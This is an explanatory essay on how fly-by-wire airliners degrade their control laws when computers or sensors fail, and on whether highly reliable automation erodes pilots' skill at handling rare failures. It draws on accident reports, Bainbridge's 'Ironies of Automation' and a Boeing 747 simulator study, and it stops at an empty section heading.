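# Fly-by-wire aircraft and rare failures: how reliable automation affects the people who must take over

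## How fly-by-wire works and what counts as an exception

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs go to computers, which move the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. Concorde had an analogue fly-by-wire system. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, was the first mass-produced airliner with a digital one, and Boeing followed with the 777 in the 1990s. Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris report in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the company's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006.

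Fly-by-wire computers fail, or stop providing some assistance, so rarely that many airline pilots experience this only in a simulator. People may handle failures worse when failures are rarer. Whether they do depends partly on the type of failure, because a fly-by-wire system can go wrong in several ways that place very different demands on a crew.

### From the stick to the surface and back

On a conventional airliner, cables, rods and pulleys carry the pilot's pull on the control column to hydraulic actuators, which move the control surfaces. The elevators on the tail raise or lower the nose, and the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft. The autopilot uses motors to move the same mechanical linkage.

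Fly-by-wire removes the chain. Two accident reports describe in detail how the Airbus A330 works without it: *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from BEA, the French accident investigation authority, and *In-flight upset* (2011), from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

When an A330 pilot pulls back on the side-stick, a short lever beside the seat, the movement is converted into an electrical signal and sent to the aircraft's three primary and two secondary flight-control computers. One primary computer, the master, combines this signal with measurements of the aircraft's speed and motion, calculates where every control surface should be, and sends the results to the other computers. Each computer drives its own surfaces, and the first primary computer normally drives the elevators. It sends a servo signal to a hydraulic actuator, which moves the elevator.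 A position sensor then reports how far the elevator moved so that the computer can correct any error.

A wider loop controls the motion of the whole aircraft. Three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) measure airspeed, altitude, attitude and the angle at which the wings meet the air. As the nose rises, the units send new values to the computers, which adjust the control surfaces until the motion matches the pilot's command.

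The control law is the rule the computers use to turn the pilot's input into movement of the control surfaces. In the A330's usual law, pulling back on the stick commands a load factor rather than an elevator angle. Load factor is the wings' lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight (1 g in level flight). Pushing the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. When the stick is centred, the computers hold 1 g, and the aircraft keeps to its path without the pilot having to trim it.

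The autopilot is a separate system. On the A330 it runs on two further computers, which also control engine thrust and put steering cues on the pilots' main displays. While the autopilot is on, these two computers send commands to the flight-control computers in place of the stick. When it disconnects, the commands come from the stick again. So even when a pilot flies an Airbus by hand, the flight-control computers still translate the commands into surface movements, usually with all their limits in force.

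### What the computers prevent, and when they stop

A wing lifts well only when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is modest. Past a critical angle, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls sharply, and the aircraft stalls. It then sinks until the nose comes down.

Flight envelope protection is a set of computer limits that stop the pilot from stalling, overspeeding or overstressing the aircraft. With full protection, a pilot can hold an A330's stick all the way back without stalling it. If the engines lack the thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends with its angle of attack still below the critical value. Traverse and colleagues give the example of a pilot who must swerve to avoid another aircraft and can focus on the flight path without worrying about a stall or the strength of the wings. In exchange, pilots gave up some authority. *(Careful)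 Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026) lists this as one of the A320's two breaks with earlier practice, along with the use of software in critical functions.

This protection needs working equipment and reliable data. When the computers lose either, they switch to a simpler control law. BEA describes the A330's laws as follows.

| Law | Fore-and-aft stick orders | Sideways stick orders | Defence against a stall |
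|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Computers hold the angle of attack below the stall |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Warning only |
| Direct | Position of elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Warning only |

The stall warning is a voice repeating "stall", a sound like a cricket, and a light. In alternate law, moving the stick forward or back still commands a load factor, as it does in normal law, so a pilot may feel little difference in pitch control even though the stall protection is gone.

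How far the control law degrades depends on what has failed. A fault in an elevator, or in a sensor on the slats or flaps, can cause a change to alternate 1. The aircraft goes to alternate 2 if the last two usable airspeed readings disagree too much, or if the airspeed value the computers are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. If none of the three ADIRUs is working, the aircraft goes to direct law and handles much like a conventional one.

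Traverse and colleagues write that the crew gets a clear warning of which control law is in force, and a central monitoring screen lists the state of the flight controls. The changes on the main flight display are smaller. Amber crosses replace the green marks at the protected limits of pitch and bank. If the primary computers have rejected all three sources of air data, a "SPD LIM" flag appears at the lower right of the speed scale, while the current and target speeds stay where they were.

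Boeing's 777 has normal, secondary and direct modes, which correspond roughly to the three Airbus laws. In normal mode, motors make the controls heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls harder can still go past it. Secondary mode drops envelope protection, as alternate law does. Losing this protection is arguably a bigger change on an Airbus, because normal law prevents the pilot from exceeding the limits.

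### Spare computers and voting sensors

Each A330 flight-control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel. The command channel calculates the positions of the control surfaces. The monitoring channel repeats the calculation with its own processor, memory and power supply, using software that a different team wrote to the same specification. If the results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer stops performing the task and another takes over. According to the ATSB, control of the elevators passes from the first primary computer to the second primary, then to the first secondary and finally to the second secondary. The secondary computers use different hardware and simpler software, so that one design error should not disable both types.

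This spare capacity exceeds what safety strictly requires. On the related A340-600, any one of four computers can control pitch. According to Traverse and colleagues, three would have met the safety objectives, and Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one already broken.

Even when the computers are working properly, they need accurate data. For most measurements, the three ADIRUs each supply a value and the computers use the median, which protects against a single wrong value. BEA's figures for a blocked speed probe give an example. If an A330 is cruising with a correct reading of 272 knots, a probe full of ice might show only 97. The average of 272, 272 and 97 is about 214 knots, while the median is still 272. If one reading differs too much from the others for too long, the computers reject its source, and for airspeed they then use the average of the remaining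 two. ATSB notes that this kind of rejection produces no warning or caution for the crew.

The method relies on sensors failing one at a time. If ice blocks two probes and the readings become 272, 97 and 97, the median is 97 and the one correct sensor looks faulty. The test for a sudden fall of 30 knots can catch this case, but it triggers a change to alternate law. Airbus had a similar problem with the angle of attack. Two of the A330's three angle-of-attack sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft slips sideways, both can err in the same direction and outvote the one on the left. The designers therefore had the computers average one sensor from each side instead of taking the median, and added further checks, which turned out to have a gap too.

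### One in a billion

Certification rules in the United States and Europe require that any failure with catastrophic consequences be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however small the calculated probability of that failure. In its guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration told designers to assume that any single component might fail on any flight.

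The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the origin of the number. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of that allowance:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The probability limit is one in a billion for each listed condition and one in ten million for the aircraft as a whole.

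Flying experience cannot confirm a number this small. The A330 and A340 had flown about 28 million hours by the time of the ATSB's report. A failure that occurs once in a billion hours would be expected 0.028 times in that period, so its absence is almost no evidence that the rate is that low. Engineers instead calculate the figure by listing the ways the system can fail and combining the probabilities.

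The limit is also a poor guide to how often pilots have to step in, because it applies only to catastrophes. The rules allow milder failures to happen more often, partly because a crew is there to deal with them. Traverse and colleagues explain this reasoning for the electrical controls of the early 1980s, on aircraft such as the Airbus A310. A control surface moving by itself counted as catastrophic, but losing a function was permissible because it increased the crew's workload only by a bearable amount. The safety case therefore depends partly on pilots being able to do the extra work. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the successor to the 1988 guidance, gives this more weight. Following an instruction from Congress, it emphasises that manufacturers should document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

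Another gap is failures that nobody listed. In *Safety of Fly-by-Wire Systems*, Hecht examined three FAA airworthiness directives, which require airlines to correct known defects. In one case, an airliner climbing through 36,000 feet pitched sharply upwards. The crew disconnected the autopilot and steadied the aircraft, but by then it had passed 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, and the stall warning had gone off. The software had used data from sensors that had already failed. Every version of the software had the same defect, and many aircraft had flown with it without incident.

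According to Hecht, designers usually understand how a single subsystem fails, but understand much less about what happens when abnormal states in two subsystems interact. The tests had missed these defects because nobody had written a requirement for the conditions that exposed them. Testing every abnormal state against every state of every connected system might be too expensive to do. Hecht concludes that these interactions are not "extremely improbable", because they do occur.

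That conclusion goes a little too far. None of the three directives describes a crash, and the one-in-a-billion limit covers only catastrophes. The examples are better evidence that the list of failure combinations used in the calculation is incomplete. A probability calculated from known combinations doesn't account for the missing ones, which are also the ones crews are least likely to have a checklist for.

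### Three kinds of exception

An exception is a situation that the automation cannot handle, or handles wrongly, so a person may have to act. In a takeover, control or judgement passes from the automation to the person. Exceptions arise in fly-by-wire aircraft in three ways.

Most computer failures require little of the crew, because another computer takes over almost at once and a message appears. Traverse and colleagues report two more serious cases. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning broke down and the equipment overheated. Both main computers for the elevators and ailerons stopped, because a batch of them contained a part that did not tolerate the specified temperatures. On an A340, an odd fault in a single component disabled all three primary computers until a reset restored them. The engineers cite both cases as proof that a second, different type of computer was worthwhile. In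 both cases, a single cause disabled several supposedly independent units.

The flight-control computers can also withdraw protections when their data disagree, even if the computers themselves are working. High-altitude ice crystals can clog the probes that measure airspeed, generally for a minute or two according to BEA. The computers then cannot determine which speed is right and change to alternate law. The autopilot may disconnect at the same time, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009. In this case the pilots are alerted that they must take over, but the aircraft has fewer protections just when their own speed readings are in doubt.

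The computers can also act on wrong data. Corrupted data led to the recall of A320 software in 2025, and the most thoroughly documented case is Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. One ADIRU began sending brief false values, or spikes, to the flight-control computers. The autopilot disconnected soon afterwards. Two minutes after the first spikes, with the autopilot off, the computers pushed the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, including nine crew members.

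The gap was in how the computers checked the angle of attack. If one of the two sensors in use strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the stray reading lasted more than one second, they rejected its source for the rest of the flight. The first spike was too short to trigger that rejection. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted one fresh sample without comparing it with the other sensors, and a second spike was present at that moment. They averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a true 2.3 degrees, got about 26, and responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. Stall protection moved the elevators four degrees nose-down, and a related function, meant to stop the nose rising at high speed, added six more.

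It was the only known pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours. ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, because a worse outcome was very unlikely. The rate was within the certification limits for that level. For the first 1.8 seconds of the pitch-down, the pilots' stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The pilots then regained control, but they also received a stream of warnings, most of them false, and the computers pitched the nose down again less than three minutes later. The crew judged that it could happen a third time, diverted to Learmonth on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. ATSB found their response timely and appropriate.

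## The argument that reliability weakens readiness

The crew of Qantas flight 72 coped well with a failure that had no known precedent. According to a long-standing argument in engineering psychology, most crews would struggle with such a rare event, and would struggle more as aircraft became more reliable. The argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote for control engineers.

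### Bainbridge's premises

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, where operators run continuous production from a control room, and took some examples from the flight deck. In numbered steps, her argument runs:

1. Designers automate what they can, which leaves people with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.
2. Taking over from the automation is one of these tasks. It requires practised control skills, an understanding of how the process behaves, and up-to-date knowledge of what it is doing.
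3. Skill and understanding fade when people don't use them, and only someone who has been following the process closely has up-to-date knowledge.
4. Reliable automation leaves people few occasions to control the process or to think hard about it.
5. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.
6. The most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

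Bainbridge illustrates the loss of control skill with an operator who has to move a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends the output swinging around the target. A former expert who now only monitors the process may control it like a novice. He may also misread the swings, because they could come from the original fault or from his own corrections.

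People learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall that knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge thought people would retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Macroresilience's blog essay *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* develops this point, arguing that the first people to monitor a new system cope well when it fails because they learned their trade without it. The weakness appears only when their successors take over, and by then going back to the older tools would make things worse because nobody knows how to use them. If this is right, a study of the first generation could find no problem.

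Operators lose track of what a system is doing much faster than they lose skill. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a process manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have that time, however much they have practiced. Some plants can avoid the problem by shutting down automatically, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept under control.

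Bainbridge cited research for several of these steps, including studies that compared novice and experienced operators. She gave no data on how people's handling of failures changes as failures become rarer. The sixth step is an inference from the others, and she worded it cautiously, writing that such systems "may need" the most training.

The paper has nonetheless been very influential. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited the original by November 2016.

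### Warnings from the flight deck

Three years before Bainbridge, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA raised similar concerns about airliners. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), they asked whether cockpit automation had already passed the point beyond which adding more would no longer improve safety. They knew of no accident or incident in which investigators had cited a loss of flying proficiency as a contributing factor, and their evidence came instead from people who trained pilots.

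At the time, copilots on large, highly automated jets often became captains on smaller, older ones, and instructors noticed that their manual skills had slipped. One training manager wrote that good first officers with as little as eight or nine months on the Lockheed L-1011 showed "inactivity or complacency" when they went back to the Boeing 707. His airline doubled their training time on regular routes. The instructors' reports are useful early signs, but nobody had measured the same pilots' skills before and after their time on the automated jets. The older aircraft also had different cockpits, so some of the difficulty may have come from unfamiliar equipment.

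Wiener and Curry also suggested that equipment of intermediate reliability might be the most troublesome, because it works often enough to seem dependable but still fails often enough to cause harm. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and become good at dealing with it, while operators of very reliable equipment rarely need to. Wiener and Curry offered this as a plausible idea for research to examine. It is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because people could handle each failure worse as reliability rises, while failures eventually become rare enough to make up for it.

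Other writers soon made similar points. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, made the argument in *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*. In a passage that Macroresilience reproduces, he wrote that when automation seldom fails, operators don't get the chance to practise basic control. They lose skill "in precisely those activities that justify their marginalised existence", and then face a situation that requires more skill than usual.

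Reason supported this with a 1987 sentence by Duncan, which says that as a plant becomes more reliable, its operators get less practice at intervening, and the interventions they still have to make become more difficult. Only the first of these claims is about operators getting worse at intervening.

### How often a pilot would meet an exception

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly reliability removes first-hand experience. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an exception occurs once in 100,000 flights and a pilot makes 10,000 flights in a career. The expected number of exceptions in that career is

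10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1.

If exceptions occur independently and are equally likely on every flight, the chance that a pilot never meets one is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The same calculation for other exception rates gives the following results.

| Exception rate (invented) | Expected number per career | Pilots who never meet one | Exceptions that fall to a pilot who has never met one before |
|---|---|---|---|
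| 1 in 1,000 flights | 10 | Almost none | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 flights | 0.01 | 99% | 99.5% |

The last column matters most for how well a takeover goes. Pilots who have dealt with an exception before handle nine out of ten exceptions when these occur once in 1,000 flights, but almost none when they occur once in 100,000.

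After that, the effect levels off. Making the exception ten times rarer again raises the share of first encounters only from 95% to 99.5%. So if lack of first-hand experience were the only problem, pilots should handle the exception worse as a system goes from poor to good, but hardly any worse as it goes from good to excellent. If their handling kept getting worse, there would have to be another cause, such as pilots becoming less likely to expect that anything will go wrong.

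The important number in this calculation is exceptions per person. Steve Waldman, commenting on the Macroresilience essay, asked whether the problem would ease if one pilot looked after 50 drones. At the invented rate of one in 100,000, the expected number of exceptions per career would rise from 0.1 to 5, and more than 99% of pilots would meet at least one. The essay's writer replied that this might help if the drones called for the pilot when they needed one, but that a person can watch only so many at a time. Airline pilots fly one aircraft at a time, so they cannot gain experience this way.

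Real exceptions are also less evenly spread than the calculation assumes. Ice crystals that clog speed probes occur in certain weather, and a faulty batch of parts affects certain aircraft. So some pilots will meet several exceptions and others none, even if the average is the same.

### Reliability and practice are different things

Bainbridge's fourth step combines how often the automation fails with how much of the work it does (the degree of automation), and these two effects need separating. A pilot who flies every approach by hand gets plenty of practice even if the autopilot never fails, but one who leaves the autopilot on whenever possible gets little. A less reliable autopilot would not help the second pilot much. If it failed on one flight in 100, it would provide 100 brief, unplanned practice sessions in a career of 10,000 flights.

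Wiener and Curry noticed that many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to keep up their manual skills. They could do this no matter how reliable it was. Reliability probably affects these skills indirectly, since people have less reason to switch off equipment that works well, but airline policy and workload can also lead pilots to leave the autopilot on.

Some of the research that writers cite in support of Bainbridge concerns the degree of automation rather than its reliability. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation. The experiment does not show whether people who monitor automation do worse when it fails once a year than when it fails once a week.

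An Airbus pilot who flies by hand in normal law practises judging the flight path and choosing when to move the stick, but the fly-by-wire protections are still in force. Handling the aircraft without those protections is a different skill, and a pilot could fly by hand throughout a long career without using it outside a simulator. Hand-flying maintains some skills, and experiments on skill retention can help establish which ones, but pilots can practise flying in the degraded control laws only during a real or simulated failure.

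### The exceptions that remain are harder

Duncan's second claim was that the remaining interventions become harder. This could make people appear to get worse even if their skill never changed.

Take another invented example. A crew faces 100 easy exceptions and mishandles 1% of them, along with one hard exception that it mishandles 30% of the time. The average mishandling probability is

(100 × 1% + 1 × 30%) ÷ 101 = 1.3%.

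Engineers then improve the automation so that it deals with 99 of the easy cases itself. One easy case and one hard case remain, and the average becomes

(1 × 1% + 1 × 30%) ÷ 2 = 15.5%.

The average is now 12 times higher, although the crew handles each kind of exception exactly as well as before. The expected number of mishandled cases has fallen from 1.3 to 0.31.

Now suppose skill really has declined, and the crew mishandles the hard case 40% of the time. The average rises to 20.5%. The total increase is about 19 percentage points, of which 14 come from the change in the mix and only 5 from the loss of skill. Someone who looked only at the averages might attribute the whole increase to lost skill.

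*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) starts from the premise that many hazardous technologies can now withstand almost any single failure by a person or a component. The accidents that still happen require several causes to combine. Many of these causes are what Reason calls latent failures, such as poor design or maintenance decisions that go unnoticed until something triggers them. The layers of defence that protect against single failures also make the system harder for its operators to understand.

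The A330's spare computers compensate for single failures, leaving the crew to handle multiple failures that share a cause, such as two speed probes icing up together.

Reason also cites an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by management and designers. These figures concern how events began, so they do not measure how well operators responded. They do suggest that when a response goes badly, the operators often did not create the difficulty they faced.

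Automation doesn't always remove the easy cases first. Designers automate what they can specify, and some of that is hard for people. Stall protection in normal law, for example, handles a dangerous situation that demands fast, accurate flying. Automation can also add new exceptions. Wiener and Curry describe the 1979 crash of a Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, after takeoff from Los Angeles. The aircraft had a device meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. If an engine lost power, the device turned its propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. A broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was working normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

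*Reflections on Human Error*, an overview of cockpit automation, suggests that automation may lead overall to "fewer, but more critical errors". That could well be true even if pilots' skills had not declined.

### People as a source of safety

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, accept Bainbridge's ironies and extend them to training, procedures and design. They object that engineers tend to treat people as unreliable components whose variability should be reduced. They call this variability "an indispensable asset" because designers can never foresee all the conditions in which people will use a system, and people adapt to fill the gaps.

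One of their examples comes from heart surgery, where new monitoring equipment made it hard for anaesthetic teams to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, the teams rearranged the display to show what they needed. They did this so routinely that they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

The objection casts doubt on the idea that more training is always the answer. Hollnagel and Dekker warn that training can narrow what people do to a fixed set of approved responses, which is of little use when something unforeseen happens. Bainbridge similarly thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

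Secondly, the argument raises a problem with the data, because the mishandling probability is the number of mishandled exceptions divided by all exceptions, including those that people handled successfully. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) points out that aviation collects large amounts of data on failures but lacks data on the behaviour behind routine success. According to the report, accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and some people have used that figure to argue for a much smaller human role. The figure leaves out the accidents that crews prevented.

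The resulting error could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews meet 1,000 exceptions and mishandle 10, a failure rate of 1%. If the records contain all 10 failures but only 40 of the 990 successes, the rate appears to be 20%.

Not everyone accepts the description of engineering behind this objection. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) wrote that after 40 years in the field she did not recognise conventional safety engineering as Hollnagel had earlier described it, except perhaps in a very few organisations with the least sophisticated methods.

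Even if Hollnagel and Dekker are right about engineers, human adaptability doesn't disprove Bainbridge's argument, because people can be essential to safety and still lose the particular skills they need in a rare failure. The anaesthetic teams had time to prepare and did the same work before every operation, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to respond to a failure he has never seen. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but were less effective under it.

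### What a fair test needs

To find out whether rarity itself makes pilots worse at handling failures, researchers need to present the same failure to pilots who have had different amounts of exposure to such events. They should keep the aircraft, the warnings and the time available the same. Comparing average performance on old and new aircraft can't isolate the effect of rarity, because the failures have changed as well as the pilots.

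The researchers also have to specify what kind of exposure they mean. Recent hand-flying, previous encounters with the same failure, and the automation's recent failure rate could each affect performance, so a good experiment would vary one while holding the others constant. It would also assign pilots to conditions at random, because those who choose to switch off the autopilot may already be more skilled or conscientious, and may perform better for that reason rather than because of practice.

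Good handling also needs to be defined in advance, because the outcome can be misleading. In 1976 a DC-9 was about to lift off from Denver when its stall warning went off falsely. The crew abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, causing severe damage and some injuries. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably still had little choice but to treat this one as real, because carrying on in an aircraft that could not fly might have been much worse.

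Simulator experiments can meet most of these conditions. Their main weakness is that they are short, so a volunteer who spends a few hours or days with reliable automation has not experienced 10,000 uneventful flights.

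## Which flying skills fade without practice

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups in instrument flying, in which a pilot relies on the instruments instead of the view outside. They used an aircraft simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice.

The participants could still control the aircraft. They kept to some targets less accurately than before, but never by enough to matter in operation. Their memory of procedures, the fixed sequences of steps that instrument flying requires, had declined much more, and by enough to matter.

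Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe two types of flying skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Hand-eye skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Cognitive skills include recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is wrong. Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, which people tend to retain once they have learned them well. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

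US rules on recent experience reflect a similar view. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules if they carry no passengers, but the limit for instrument flying is six months. *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill* (Seltzer and McBrayer, 1971) also supported a limit. It found an apparent decline in instrument flying skill among 70 private and commercial pilots who had held their licences for between six months and nine years.

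Airline pilots, by contrast, fly all the time but leave much of the work to automation. Bainbridge expected that kind of disuse to erode skill too. But pilots can still practise by switching the automation off or by closely checking its work while it flies. Casner and colleagues studied how well airline pilots' skills had lasted.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The researchers recruited 16 volunteers, seven captains and nine first officers, who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. All said they had practised hand flying on basic instruments extensively when they first learned to fly. Each spent about five hours at the simulator, including lunch, and flew into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. Another 747 pilot, working with the researchers, sat in the other seat and did routine tasks on request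 but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with three combinations of equipment:

- **Autoflight:** the autopilot steered and the autothrottle controlled the engines.
- **Manual control:** the pilot steered by following the flight director, a cue on the display that shows which way to steer. The autothrottle stayed on.
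- **Raw data and manual control:** the pilot had no autopilot or flight director, and worked out each correction from the basic instruments.

The pilots flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which they gave up the landing and climbed away. They used autoflight only for the arrival. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error, as did letting a course needle reach the end of its scale.

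| Task | Autoflight | Manual control | Raw data and manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, speed | 8% (4 of 48) | 23% (11 of 48) | 15% (7 of 48) |
| Arrival, altitude | 2% (1 of 48) | 10% (5 of 48) | 10% (5 of 48) |
| Approach, speed | – | 0% (0 of 48) | 6% (3 of 48) |
| Approach, glide slope (the radio beam that marks the descent path) | – | 0% (0 of 16) | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Missed approach, speed | – | 6% (2 of 32) | 38% (12 of 32) |

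Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were "mostly intact", with some rust. The differences in the arrival and approach were not statistically significant. In the missed approach, however, the odds of a speed error were nine times higher on raw data:

(12 ÷ 20) ÷ (2 ÷ 30) = 9.

The paper's text attributes the higher risk to the manual control condition, but its table shows that the errors occurred when pilots flew on raw data. A 38% error rate is also high for a skill that is mostly intact. The researchers suggest that the fast pace of a missed approach overwhelmed some pilots.

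About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time in autoflight, 11.7% under manual control and 6.9% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more did not make significantly more errors following the programmed route.

### Navigating without the flight computer

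On a normal flight, the flight management computer stores the route, shows the aircraft's position on a map and switches to each new leg automatically. For the navigation test, the pilots had to navigate without it, using VOR radio beacons, which a pilot tunes one after another. They had all learned this method in early training, but none still practised it.

All but one pilot tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one managed to fly to it. Most of the errors came later:

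- Seven pilots (44%) misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who still can't see the runway has to give up the landing.
- Six (38%) didn't fly the published heading after that point.
- Four (25%) didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart.
- Three (19%) descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.

Four pilots also read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

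Nearly everyone could work the equipment, so the researchers concluded that the pilots had trouble managing the navigation. The pilots didn't check the chart regularly, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next, tasks the computer largely does for them.

The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the computer and 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which means mind-wandering accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. With only 16 pilots, the correlation is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83.

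Casner and colleagues think the weaker pilots may have lost the skill because they stopped following the computer's work. That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. Some people may concentrate less well, which would make them both daydream more and navigate worse.

### Three failures without a warning

The researchers then introduced three instrument failures. They had secretly disabled the system that normally alerts the crew to such failures, so the pilots had to notice them unaided. In two cases, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, but other instruments in the cockpit were still correct. In the third, the researchers blocked the pitot-static system, which measures the air pressures used to calculate airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

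| | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | Blocked pitot-static system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the failure | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Result | 75% left their assigned altitude | 38% left their assigned heading | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each problem, but many did not deal with it in time. With the faulty altimeter, all five pilots who failed to cross-check left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who cross-checked. The heading failure was the hardest to diagnose, and seven of the 16 pilots never diagnosed it. Werfelman (2015) mistakenly calls it the easiest in *Use It or Lose It*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation.

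The blocked pitot-static system had the most serious results. Fifteen pilots followed the false airspeed until they triggered the stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other eight had between four and 13.

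Many of the pilots had trouble even though all but one diagnosed the airspeed failure at some point. Comparing the airspeed displays did not help, so the pilots had to judge from the aircraft's attitude and thrust whether the displayed speed made sense.

The number of stall warnings also correlated strongly with how much a pilot's mind had wandered during the whole session (0.76). Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, the refresher sessions that airlines require, but they did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides, similarly notes that airlines practise each abnormal event using a single example. Some pilots may therefore never have learned a general method for handling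 bad readings, rather than having forgotten one.

### What the 747 experiment cannot separate

The experiment can't show how much skill any pilot had lost, because the researchers had no earlier scores to compare with. They also didn't test pilots who had spent their careers flying without the automation, and such pilots might have made just as many errors.

The sample was only 16 pilots, all volunteers, who may have been more confident or skilled than average. Only two at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. Comparing them with the other 14 had little chance of detecting a benefit from practice, so the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence against one. The 747-400 also isn't a fly-by-wire aircraft, so its pilots lost no flight envelope protection when the airspeed readings failed.

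Some later writing has treated the study as a measurement of how fast pilots forget. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses an exponential model of skill without practice:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt),

where R(t) is the skill left after time t and λ is the rate of forgetting. To estimate λ, Leonidov cites Casner and colleagues for a decline of about 30% in cognitive skills over four months. That would make λ about 0.089 per month, and skill would fall to Leonidov's minimum of 80% in about two and a half months. But Casner and colleagues measured no such decline, and their pilots were flying regularly. The four-month gap comes from the 1971 experiment. Leonidov reviews earlier work and proposes a training programme, but doesn't test any pilots.

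### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

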